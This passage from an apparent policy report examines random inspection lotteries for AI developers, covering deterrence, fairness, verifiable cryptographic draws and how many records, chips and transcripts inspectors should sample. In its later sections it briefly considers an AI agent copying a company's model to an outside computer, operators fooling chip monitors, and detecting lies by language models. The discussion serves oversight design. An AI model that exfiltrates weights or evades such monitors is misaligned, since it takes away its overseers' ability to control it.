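After four years without a visit, the developer starts to violate the rules. The regulator may have been well staffed throughout, since a developer with a 0.4 chance of a visit each year has a 13 per cent chance of going four years without one. If the regulator tried harder, it would not immediately restore deterrence, because the developer cannot see the effort until a visit happens. In this example, a single visit that found nothing would raise the developer's estimate of the yearly chance of a visit back to 0.33.

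Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits can lead to violations even when a functioning inspector is trying as hard as it can. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, and the run may have to be extremely long if firms are patient. The model also assumes the relationship ends when an inspector finds a violation, whereas an AI developer would normally pay a fine and stay in business.

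Firms can also learn about the regulator from its inspections of other firms. In Brazil, mayors could work out the odds in any one audit lottery but did not know how many lotteries would follow. Avis and colleagues found that auditing one more neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in municipalities with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about the audit. There are only a handful of AI developers, so news of each inspection would probably reach all of them.

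A regulator can publish how many inspections it has completed, including those that found nothing. Developers that had not been inspected would then see that inspectors had visited others. If the regulator published only its penalties, a year of clean inspections would look the same as a year with no inspections.

If the regulator is short of staff, publishing the count reveals this to every developer at once. But developers may find out anyway. CPA Practice Advisor's *Companies Undertake More Aggressive Tax Positions When IRS Budget is Cut* describes research in which companies seemed to give more weight to the IRS's projected budget than to recent audit rates. A protected minimum budget is a better remedy. In the table, it keeps the expected chance of a visit above 0.25 however long the silence lasts, and it starts from the same average. Lukyanov reaches a similar conclusion about raising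 an inspector's minimum capacity. However, the regulator makes fewer visits in years when it is well staffed, and the legislature has to fund the minimum in bad years.

### Secret dates and secret odds

A regulator could try to prevent all this learning by keeping its scheme secret, but it matters which part it hides. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated repeated audits in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* and found that random scheduling added surprise only if the auditor withheld the drawn dates from the firm. There is therefore a strong case for hiding the dates until inspectors arrive, and the regulator can publish them afterwards.

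The case for hiding the odds is much weaker, because a developer can respond only to the odds it believes it faces. If a 0.25 chance of inspection is just enough to deter violations and the regulator keeps it secret, a developer that guesses 0.35 will comply and one that guesses 0.15 will not. Secrecy helps only if developers tend to guess too high. It may also reduce the drop in compliance after a visit, as it seemed to in Kasper and Rablen's experiment, but that drop may not occur outside the laboratory.

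Known odds can deter. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment in which Brazil's federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would choose 30 of them at random for an audit in a year's time. The announcement raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. This is better evidence for a published lottery than Olken's Indonesian experiment, because the audits in Olken's experiment were certain.

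Telling people that they were selected at random does not seem to weaken an audit's effect either. The IRS tells taxpayers when their audit is random, while the British tax authority does not. Advani and colleagues note that in both countries the later increase in tax was worth about 1.5 times what the audits recovered.

Secret odds would also be harder to defend in court. Even a fair lottery produces results that look unfair. If a regulator draws three of twelve developers each year, there is about an even chance that at least one developer will be inspected three or more times in the first four years. That developer might well claim that officials had singled it out. The regulator could reply that such runs are normal if the odds were published, but if they were secret, it would have to reveal them or ask the court to trust it. The problem could be worse under the EU's AI Act, which requires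 officials to give reasons when they demand access to a model.

Keeping the odds secret could also reduce public trust in the regulator. Officials could lower a favoured developer's odds of inspection to almost nothing, and neither its rivals nor the legislature would notice for years. Developers that hire former inspectors might also learn the odds, which would give them an advantage over the rest. Proving that the draw was honest would not help much, because the odds themselves could still be unfair.

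A regulator could instead publish the formula and the minimum chance of inspection for every developer, while keeping the company data it uses confidential. Each developer could see its own odds and challenge a mistake. It could also work out which figures to change to lower its odds, so the regulator would have to use some of its inspections to check those figures.

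## Whether a lottery is fair, and how to prove it was honest

A developer selected for inspection may call the result unfair even if the regulator published its odds and ran an honest draw. The right answer depends on whether the company means that developers should not all have had the same chance, that officials picked it for a bad reason, or only that the process feels unfair to go through.

### Equal chances

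The argument that fairness requires equal odds has four premises.

1. An inspection is a burden, even for a firm that has done nothing wrong.
2. The regulator cannot inspect every firm, and it cannot divide a few inspections into equal shares for all.
3. When firms have equal claims to escape a burden that nobody can share out, giving each the same chance of it treats them equally.
4. The firms on the list have equal claims.

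The easiest premise to attack is that all the firms have an equal claim to be left alone. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon has a weaker claim than one whose model could not, so riskier developers seem to deserve more scrutiny. This objection applies only to uniform draws, since a regulator can weight the odds by risk tier. But the fairness of the lottery then depends on where the regulator sets the line between tiers. In the stratified draw described earlier, if a developer just crossed the line, its chance of inspection would rise from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2.

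Another objection is that equal odds of inspection can burden small companies more. If an inspection occupies 20 employees for a month, it takes up 10 per cent of the staff at a company of 200 people and 0.4 per cent at a company of 5,000. With the same odds, the small company can expect to lose 25 times as large a share of its working time. To equalise that share by lowering the small company's odds, the regulator would have to cut them from 1 in 4 to 1 in 100. The company's expected penalty for a violation would then fall from $2m to $80,000, which would deter very little.

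The regulator would do better to leave the odds of selection unchanged and reduce the burden of inspection, by making shorter visits to small companies or paying for their staff's time. Academics have proposed compensating taxpayers for random audits, and those proposals inspired the experiment in *Rewarding Honest Taxpayers*. The case for compensation is weak for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI development, but stronger if a law also covers much smaller ones.

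Equal chances may not be enough to make a lottery fair. Spiekermann, in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that it should also be possible to tell the losers truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way. For example, a regulator might decide to inspect every developer whose registration number ends in 7. If nobody has looked up the numbers, each developer may seem equally likely to be picked, but the result was settled when they registered. By Spiekermann's standard, the regulator can give the losers a good reason to accept the result only if the outcome of the draw is still open when it sets the rules.

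### Keeping bad reasons out

The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries on different grounds. Applied to inspections, the argument runs as follows.

1. Officials who choose whom to inspect may act on bad reasons, such as a grudge, a bribe or a wish to please a minister.
2. In a lottery, no reason of any kind affects whose name comes up.
3. A lottery therefore keeps bad reasons out of the choice, but it keeps out good ones too.
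4. A regulator should use a lottery when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good reasons it loses.

Stone calls this the sanitizing effect. *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (Stone, 2010) examines the claims that lotteries settle choices that reasons leave open, that they are fair, and that they improve incentives, and concludes that all three depend on this effect. The test of weighing bad reasons against good ones comes from Stone's later book, *The Luck of the Draw*, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

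The earlier example of twelve developers shows roughly how demanding that test is. Inspecting the three most dangerous developers prevented $60m of harm, a uniform lottery prevented $19.5m, and a weighted lottery with a minimum chance of 0.1 prevented $43.8m. Suppose that officials with a free choice sometimes protect friends at the three dangerous developers and inspect three safer ones instead, which prevents only $6m. The uniform lottery then prevents more harm than free choice only if officials do this more than 75 per cent of the time, and the weighted lottery does so if they do it more than 30 per cent of the time. An honest regulator would therefore prevent much less harm by drawing uniformly, but a weighted lottery is worth using even if the risk of favouritism is only moderate.

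This comparison counts only the harm that inspections prevent. It leaves out the wrong done to a company that officials inspect out of spite. Many people would object to such an inspection even if it turned up something useful.

The protection also ends once the draw is over. *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), a blog post about Stone's book, quotes Stone conceding this about officials chosen by lot, whom powerful people can approach as soon as they know the names. Similarly, once a developer is drawn, its lobbyists can press for a short inspection, and an official with a grudge can arrange a long one. A regulator that wants the full benefit of a lottery has to fix the scope of the inspection and the scale of penalties before the draw.

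### Random searches and the choice of pool

Harcourt and Meares (2011), in *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, argue that suspicion and chance can work together, in reply to critics who often complain that random searches fall on people whom nobody suspects. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and courts usually expect police to suspect the particular person they search. Harcourt and Meares point out that police mostly suspect people because they belong to some group, such as drivers going very fast or pedestrians with a bulge in a pocket. If everyone in the group is suspicious enough to justify a search, police have no good reason to prefer one member to another, so they should choose at random.

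In one of their examples, police ask to search every third or fifth car they stop for driving at 90 to 95 miles an hour. They would also let investigators pick at random among people who traded a company's shares around the time of important news. An AI regulator could similarly draw at random from all the developers that had filed a late incident report.

Harcourt and Meares collected much evidence that discretion allows bad reasons to influence selection. In Illinois in 2008, for example, police were about 2.5 times as likely to search minority drivers as white drivers, but found contraband in 15.1 per cent of searches of minority drivers and 24.4 per cent of searches of white drivers. Average success rates are an imperfect test of bias, but these suggest that officers searched minority drivers on weaker grounds.

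The obvious objection to random selection is that targeted searches catch more offenders. Harcourt and Meares answer that targeting may increase crime if the people police target respond less to the risk of a search than the people police ignore. The same worry applies to low-risk developers, which may relax if nobody inspects them. Harcourt and Meares add that the Constitution need not require the most efficient policing. This second argument is less useful to a regulator, which has to justify its use of inspectors by results as well as by law.

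They also accept that a random draw from a biased pool gives a biased result. If police set up checkpoints only in Black neighbourhoods, the arrests will be skewed however carefully officers randomise the stops. They propose compensating people who are searched without result when a checkpoint finds too little, so that police pay for choosing pools badly. An AI regulator could distort a lottery the same way, by drawing a tier boundary to include a company it disliked. Some of their schemes are also less random than they sound. Stopping every tenth pedestrian limits an officer's discretion, but anyone watching can predict the next stop by counting.

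In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that OSHA inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. But a judge can grant one without evidence against that employer if officials chose the workplace under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A published lottery would probably qualify.

### Tax audits that fell more heavily on Black taxpayers

Officials can produce an unfair pattern of inspections without any bad motive. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, then checked the estimates against records in which some people had stated their race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to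 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. The IRS audited about 3 per cent of Black claimants and 1 per cent of others. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit. The table shows the audit rates each would have produced, with a uniform draw added for comparison.

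| How the authority chooses claimants | Black claimants audited (per cent) | Other claimants audited (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00 | 1.04 |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84 | 1.09 |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31 | 1.23 |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45 | 1.71 |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74 | 1.63 |
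| Uniform draw | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The gap arose largely because the IRS's main programme for these audits aimed to find people who had claimed too much in credits, often by listing a child who did not qualify. Such mistakes were more common on Black claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that one reason is a rule that stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support the child. But the claimants who underpaid most typically hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. If the IRS had looked for the largest underpayments of any kind, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others.

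The IRS would also have paid more for each audit. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs it about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. That difference gives an agency with little money a reason to keep looking for small errors that are cheap to find.

A uniform draw among claimants would have removed the disparity by giving everyone the same chance of being audited. A lottery weighted by the IRS's scores would have kept much of it. Elzayn and colleagues could simulate the other rules only because the IRS had audited nearly 72,000 taxpayers at random.

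An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by scoring developers on faults that are easy to find, such as late forms and missing signatures, which would send inspectors mainly to companies with small legal departments. To avoid this, it would first need to say what it was trying to achieve, which tax authorities do not always do. *Democratic Accountability and Tax Enforcement* (Blank and Osofsky, 2024) quotes a GAO finding that the IRS had not defined fairness for audit selection.

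### How fair random audits seem

There is little evidence on whether random inspections seem fair to the people inspected. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, describes research in which taxpayers whose audits changed nothing rated the tax system as more just than did those who owed money or received a refund. This is mildly encouraging for random selection, which produces many audits that change nothing. But the research compared audit outcomes, not ways of choosing whom to audit.

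The form of an audit may also affect how people see it. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of people known to have been audited. Most of those who had met an auditor in person said they had been audited, but most of those audited by post said they never had. People are unlikely to resent an audit they did not notice, but an AI developer would notice an inspection.

None of this research covers companies or compares random audits with targeted ones. Random selection could seem fairer because it implies no accusation, which would matter to a developer whose investors read about the visit in the news. But a careful developer could find it less fair if it lost a month of its engineers' time to an inspection that nothing in its conduct had prompted. A regulator could test this by surveying inspected firms in a larger industry, since a dozen AI developers would be too few to learn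 much from.

### Two rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Courts can find it hard to decide whether officials acted for a bad reason, as a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government illustrates. That dispute was about which companies the government would buy from, not about an inspection, and a lottery would not have helped make that decision.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News'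 *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the decision reasonable and rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The full court had not decided by late November whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

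The rulings applied different laws, so both can stand. But they arose from the same dispute, and the judges disagreed about whether the government had retaliated. If a regulator free to choose its targets inspected a developer soon after a similar dispute, a court might have to decide whether the inspection was retaliation.

A lottery would settle the question only if the developer could be sure the draw was honest. Suppose observers think there is a 10 per cent chance that officials would rig a draw to catch a critic, and the critic is one of three developers drawn from twelve. A rigged draw would always select the critic, while an honest one would do so a quarter of the time, so observers should now put the chance of rigging at 31 per cent. If the same developer is drawn again the next year, the chance rises to 64 per cent. An honest regulator would therefore need a way to prove it had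 not cheated.

Even a perfect proof would protect a developer only from a retaliatory inspection. The government could still cancel its contracts.

### Why a regulator should tie its own hands

Officials may also want to override a draw for reasons other than a grudge. The draw might pick a developer that inspectors visited last month, or one about to release a model the government badly wants. It might also miss the developer everyone is worried about.

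A single exception can do a lot of damage. Suppose officials quietly repeat the usual draw of three developers from twelve if it includes a certain well-connected developer, and let the second result stand. That developer's chance of inspection falls from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent. If an inspected violator can expect to pay $8m, the expected penalty for a violation falls from $2m to $0.5m, so the developer has good reason to skip a test that costs $2m.

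Commitment also helps a regulator that has no favourites. In the inspection game described earlier, developers violated 10 per cent of the time because the regulator weighed each inspection against its cost. Suppose a violation does $5m of harm unless inspectors catch it, and an inspection still costs $0.4m and catches 80 per cent of violations. In equilibrium, harm and inspections together cost an average of $0.5m per developer a year. If the regulator instead commits to inspecting each developer with a probability just above 0.25, developers comply, and the only cost is inspections, at about $0.1m per developer a year. For twelve developers, the total falls from $6m a year to about $1.2m.

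Game theorists call this inspector leadership, because the inspector announces the odds first and the other side responds to them. Von Stengel shows that it also works when an inspector spreads visits over time. In the earlier case of one visit in four quarters, an inspector who commits to the odds makes the other side obey the rules until the visit, though it still violates them afterwards. If a detected violation does a fifth as much damage as an undetected one, von Stengel's formulas imply that commitment reduces the inspector's expected loss by 24 per cent without changing the odds of a visit.

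Such a promise is hard to keep because a regulator short of money will want to skip inspections that find nothing. Von Stengel therefore describes the inspector as using something like a roulette wheel, with odds that the other side can verify.

A regulator can still respond to new information without breaking its promise. If it learns something alarming about a developer that was not drawn, it can add an inspection and record the reason, while still making every visit the draw requires.

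### A draw that outsiders can check

A regulator needs to prove that its draw was honest without announcing the result in advance. The basic method can be done with paper and an envelope. Suppose the regulator wants to pick one of the twelve developers, numbered 0 to 11. It writes down a number in that range, say 7, seals it in the envelope and gives the envelope to a court. A week later, someone independent of the regulator publicly draws a number from the same range, say 9. The regulator adds the two numbers, divides the total by 12 and inspects the developer whose number matches the remainder. Here 16 divided by 12 leaves 4, so it inspects developer 4.

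When the regulator sealed its number in the envelope, it did not yet know the public number, so it could not choose one that would select a particular developer. The developers know the public number but not the sealed one, so as far as they can tell, any of them could be the target. After the visit, the court opens the envelope and everyone can check the sum.

A computer can do the same thing without a court or an envelope.

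1. In December, the regulator publishes its list of developers, their odds and the formula for the draw. It also names the source of the public random value and the exact time at which it will use it.
2. It generates a secret seed, a random number about 77 digits long, and publishes the seed's cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the seed can calculate the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the seed, or find a second seed with the same fingerprint.
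3. At the time it named, an outside source publishes a random value.
4. The regulator combines the seed and the random value with each developer's number, calculates a fingerprint of each combination, and selects the three developers with the lowest ones. It keeps the result secret.
5. Inspectors make the visits.
6. The regulator publishes the seed. Anyone can confirm that it matches the December fingerprint, and repeat the calculation to see whom inspectors should have visited.

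The length of the seed keeps the result secret. If the seed had only six digits, a developer could calculate the fingerprints of all one million possible seeds in about a second, see which one matched and learn who was next. With a 77-digit seed, no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of the possible seeds.

The order of the steps makes the draw checkable. The regulator fixes its seed before the random value appears, so it cannot choose a seed that produces the result it wants. It also publishes the rules while the outcome is still open, so a selected developer can truthfully be told, as Spiekermann requires, that the draw could easily have picked another.

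### Where a verifiable draw can fail

A corrupt official who knew the seed could rig the draw if they also controlled the public random value. The US standards agency NIST runs a beacon that publishes a new random value every minute. But NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, which the FRONTIER Act would put in charge of overseeing AI developers, so a developer that distrusted the department might distrust the beacon too. The regulator could combine the beacon's value with one from another country, or let each developer contribute a number. As long as the seed stays secret, a developer can't use its number to steer the draw, because it can't predict how any number would affect the result.

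A more ordinary danger is that the seed leaks. Anyone who knows it can work out the targets as soon as the random value appears, perhaps months before the visits. To limit this, the regulator could make a separate draw each month. It would publish twelve fingerprints in December and reveal each seed at the end of its month, without disclosing anything about later months. It would also reveal the seeds for months without visits, so outsiders could confirm it had not skipped any.

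The regulator might also refuse to reveal a seed that would expose a broken promise, and claim to have lost it. If it could then run the draw again, it would have the same power as officials who quietly repeat a draw. A law could treat a missing seed as proof of misconduct. Alternatively, the regulator could split the seed between, say, a court, a legislative auditor and itself, so that any two could reconstruct it. No single holder could then lose or leak the seed.

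The calculation would work just as well on a list that left out a developer, although rivals would probably notice the omission on a list of twelve. The draw also cannot show what inspectors did on a visit. A regulator could keep its promise to visit a favoured developer by sending one inspector for an afternoon, so it should publish the length and scope of each visit along with the seed.

Brazil's government proved its audit lotteries were honest more simply, by drawing the municipalities in public at the state bank that runs the national lottery and inviting journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. Mayors learned the result at the same time as everyone else, but this did limited damage because auditors examined money the municipalities had already spent. An AI regulator could use a public draw to choose which developers' old safety tests to examine, and most people would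 find it easier to trust than a fingerprint. The regulator would need to keep the result secret if it were choosing whom to visit by surprise to check current practices.

A public draw is also hard to check when the odds depend on confidential data, such as how much computing power each developer used. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that government agencies commit to their decision rules in advance and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they followed them. Such a proof can convince outsiders that a calculation is correct without revealing the figures behind it. A regulator could prove that it had applied its published formula to every developer's data, but someone would still have to check that the data were true and the formula was fair.

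## What an AI inspector could usefully draw at random

A fair draw can still waste inspectors' time if the regulator draws the wrong thing. An AI inspector could draw developers, models, training runs, safety commitments, incident records, staff to interview or data-centre chips. The value of the draw depends on how many of each there are, how much time and money it takes to check one, and how much harm a missed one could do.

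### Seven units compared

The figures in this table are rough orders of magnitude, for illustration.

| Unit | How many | Cost to check one | Harm from missing a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 to 12 in the industry | $300,000 to several million dollars | Possibly catastrophic |
| Leading models | A few at each developer | Weeks of testing | Possibly catastrophic |
| Training runs | A few very large ones, thousands of small ones | Days or weeks | High for the largest, low for most others |
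| Safety commitments | Dozens at each developer | Days | Depends on the promise |
| Incident records | Thousands or more | Minutes or hours | Usually low |
| Staff interviews | Hundreds or more | Days, including preparation | Usually low |
| Chips | Hundreds of thousands or more | A couple of hours | Very low |

Random selection is most useful in the lower rows, where units are plentiful and easy to check, and where missing one does little harm. A regulator can examine every developer and every leading model. For training runs and commitments, it could check all the high-risk ones and a random sample of the rest. For example, it should always check that a developer has kept a promise to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

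For interviews, an inspector may do better to draw pieces of work at random than people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes this because one person usually can't answer questions about a whole project. The developer suggests who should attend, but the auditors check its list against the project's history and can summon anyone who played a significant part. This stops the developer from sending only its best-prepared staff.

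### How many records to read

Suppose that a fraction f of a developer's records show a violation, and inspectors read n of them at random. If the developer has a very large number of records, the probability of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records contain a violation, inspectors have to read 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a shortcut, the rule of three, which divides 3 by the violation rate. This gives 300 records at a rate of 1 per cent and 3,000 at 0.1 per cent. The number needed is almost the same whether the developer has 50,000 records or 5 million.

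In a small population, each good item that inspectors check makes the next one more likely to be bad. If K of N items are bad, the probability becomes

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a developer has made 40 lesser safety commitments and broken two. Checking 10 at random gives a 44 per cent chance of finding a broken one, and reaching 95 per cent takes 31 checks. The formula for large populations would ask for 59, more than the developer has made.

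Both formulas assume that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only a share d, f becomes f × d in the first formula. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) applies this adjustment to transcripts of AI agents at work. To rule out a violation rate of 5 per cent, it recommends about 75 transcripts for human readers who catch 80 per cent of violations, and about 120 for an automated scanner that catches half. Under the same assumptions, ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes 373 and 598 transcripts respectively.

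A clean sample is easy to overinterpret. If inspectors read 299 of 100,000 records perfectly and find no violations, they can be fairly confident that the violation rate is below 1 per cent, but there could still be almost 1,000 violations. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent at all of twelve developers, they would need to read 546 records from each, because any of the clean samples could be due to luck.

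How inspectors spread their reading also matters. Suppose one of a developer's 20 equally large teams is careless and a fifth of its records are bad, so 1 per cent of all records are bad. Reading 299 records drawn at random from the whole company finds at least one bad record about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors could save travel and briefings by drawing three teams and reading 100 records from each, but they would then have only a 15 per cent chance of visiting the careless team.

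### One disastrous record

Suppose a developer has 100,000 records of its AI agents' work, and only one shows an agent copying the company's best model to an outside computer. Inspectors who read 299 records at random have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. They would have to read 95,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. Random sampling works well for detecting late reports and ignored alerts, which are common and do harm mainly through their combined effect, but it is nearly useless for finding a single event that is disastrous by itself.

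A weak check of every record is much better for that purpose. A scanner that read all 100,000 and recognised half of serious violations would have a 50 per cent chance of catching the copying. People could read a random sample of the records the scanner had cleared to estimate how much it misses. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* recommends drawing from the cleared records because sampling the whole collection wastes effort on those the scanner has flagged.

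Inspectors can also pick out records that look odd. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading cases where an agent succeeded in suspiciously few steps, because it may have found an unintended shortcut.

Sampling can find a rare event if the event leaves many traces. For example, a secret training run may be the only one of its kind, but it occupies thousands of chips.

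### From sampled chips to constant monitoring

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built an inspection plan on this idea. At random moments, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model it was training, so the owner couldn't swap in false data just before a save. Inspectors would draw chips at random by serial number and examine them on site or at a neutral location. The owner would then have to match every fingerprint to the records of a permitted training run.

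By Shavit's figures, a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the FRONTIER Act's threshold, would occupy about 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. If the owner had 100,000 chips, the run would use 4 per cent of them, and a random draw of 57 chips would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one used in the run. Shavit's fuller calculation, which allows for chips that have not saved a fingerprint, gives about 60 inspections a year. Catching runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

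Shavit also estimated that 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for training runs of around 10²⁵ operations, if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features, and the plan depended on solving open technical problems, such as how to detect a faked training record.

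More recent proposals use random draws for related tasks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests re-running random segments of a training run to check the developer's reported results, and tracing random samples of chips from factory to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a developer that hides a large run by splitting it into many small ones. A possible remedy it describes is to require every run to start from random values that a verifier can reproduce, so that the developer can't secretly continue training an earlier model.

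Random selection may be most practical today for checking where chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the US government pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner that had smuggled the chips to another country would struggle to get them back in time. If 2 per cent of an owner's chips were missing, requesting 149 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

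Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace broken chips. In the study they cite, the replacement rate was about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips replaces about 450 a year, and 149 requests would add a third to the work. An owner of 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year, so the same number of requests would more than quadruple the work.

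Returning the chips also makes deception harder than it is during a visit. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly used dummy servers with genuine-looking serial numbers to fool inspectors. Choosing serial numbers at random would not have exposed the dummies if inspectors read only the labels, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works.

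Several proposals would monitor chips constantly to find out what they are doing. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a data centre's network traffic, so that the operator can prove the centre ran no undeclared work.

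In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current a chip draws. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 separately monitored chips raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face about 11,000 an hour and would have to combine the signals or investigate only a sample. The monitor can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording what permitted work looks like.

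### What inspectors can see

Inspectors can draw only from what a developer shows them. Brundage and colleagues describe four grades of audit. In the lowest, auditors mainly question the model from outside, so they can sample its answers but little else. In the second, they also receive samples of training and testing logs and repeat some of the company's own safety tests. In the third, they have access to every system and decision, and the highest grade adds destructive tests on samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues estimate that either of the top two grades would cost several million dollars a year.

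A secret training run may not appear on any list the developer provides. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine random sampling of logs with compute accounting, which means tracking how a company used its computing power and looking for unexplained gaps. This is technically difficult, and they expect that auditors in the lower grades will have to trust the company's figures.

Outside investigators can be given narrow access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI answering seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with employee-like access, according to *Embedded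 Assessments for Frontier AI*.

Goyal and colleagues trained simulated auditors on three tasks to test whether more data can make up for poor access. In one task, the auditor measured how differently a small model treated two groups of people, and it gained more from asking extra questions than from seeing inside the model. In another, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question. An auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many it saw, because d in the formula for imperfect inspectors was effectively zero.

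The third task was to detect lies by large language models, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. An auditor that trained on 3,000 transcripts but saw only the models' outputs averaged 0.90. One that trained on 100 transcripts but could also see one internal layer averaged 0.92, and one that had both the larger training set and the internal layer averaged 0.98. But when the best-equipped auditors faced kinds of lie they had not trained on, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An inspector should therefore be wary of assuming a high detection probability for a new kind of violation.

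Developers' own auditors must also choose what to inspect. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a plan based on risk instead of a fixed rotation. Under standard professional practice, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years, and the board approves a schedule that usually covers the next twelve months. Managers who see the schedule could tell which areas won't be audited that year. A company could avoid this by leaving a few places on the schedule for areas drawn at random during the year.

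Gomez and colleagues also warn against checking only a company's policies. Before its 2017 breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had not fixed known security flaws. An inspector who read the policies could have approved them, while one who drew a sample of systems and checked for missing fixes would have had a chance of finding the problem.

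Surprise can be useful even when auditors work at a company all year. Under the proposal for comprehension audits, auditors study a piece of work without telling the people responsible. They then arrange a meeting too soon for the staff to learn what they should already have known. If the meeting does not happen in time, the work goes on hold. Auditors may drop a case they chose themselves if the evidence looks good, but they must hold a meeting for every case picked at random, because otherwise their judgement would bias the sample.

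### Companies that sell or use high-risk AI

A lottery among firms is more useful where there are many firms and missing one is rarely a disaster. The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. National market surveillance authorities, which already check product safety, generally enforce these rules, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, lets these authorities inspect premises without notice. The AI Office, by contrast, has to warn a frontier developer before evaluating a model.

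The same regulation requires authorities to choose their checks by risk, considering factors such as complaints and past violations. That probably rules out relying on a uniform lottery, but a weighted one should be allowed. The authorities also have little experience on which to base a risk score. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), nobody had announced an enforcement action under the Act by early 2026, although its bans on some uses of AI had been enforceable since August 2025. Checks chosen by lottery would give authorities data for a better score.

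Sellers have to register high-risk systems in an EU database before putting them on the market, which gives authorities a list to draw from. But a company that wrongly decides its system is not high-risk may be missing from it, so inspectors should also draw some names from other sources, such as public contracts or trade directories.

### One plan for both groups

Suppose a regulator oversees twelve frontier developers and 3,000 other companies that sell or use high-risk AI. Each year it spends 500 inspector-days examining each frontier developer. The table shows how it might divide those days.

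| Work at each developer | How inspectors choose | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 leading models and the runs that produced them | All of them | 200 |
| 20 commitments that guard against catastrophe | All of them | 100 |
| 10 of the 40 other commitments | At random | 50 |
| 373 incident and access records | At random | 25 |
| 17 pieces of research work, with staff interviews | At random | 85 |
| Complaints, odd records and follow-up | By judgement | 40 |

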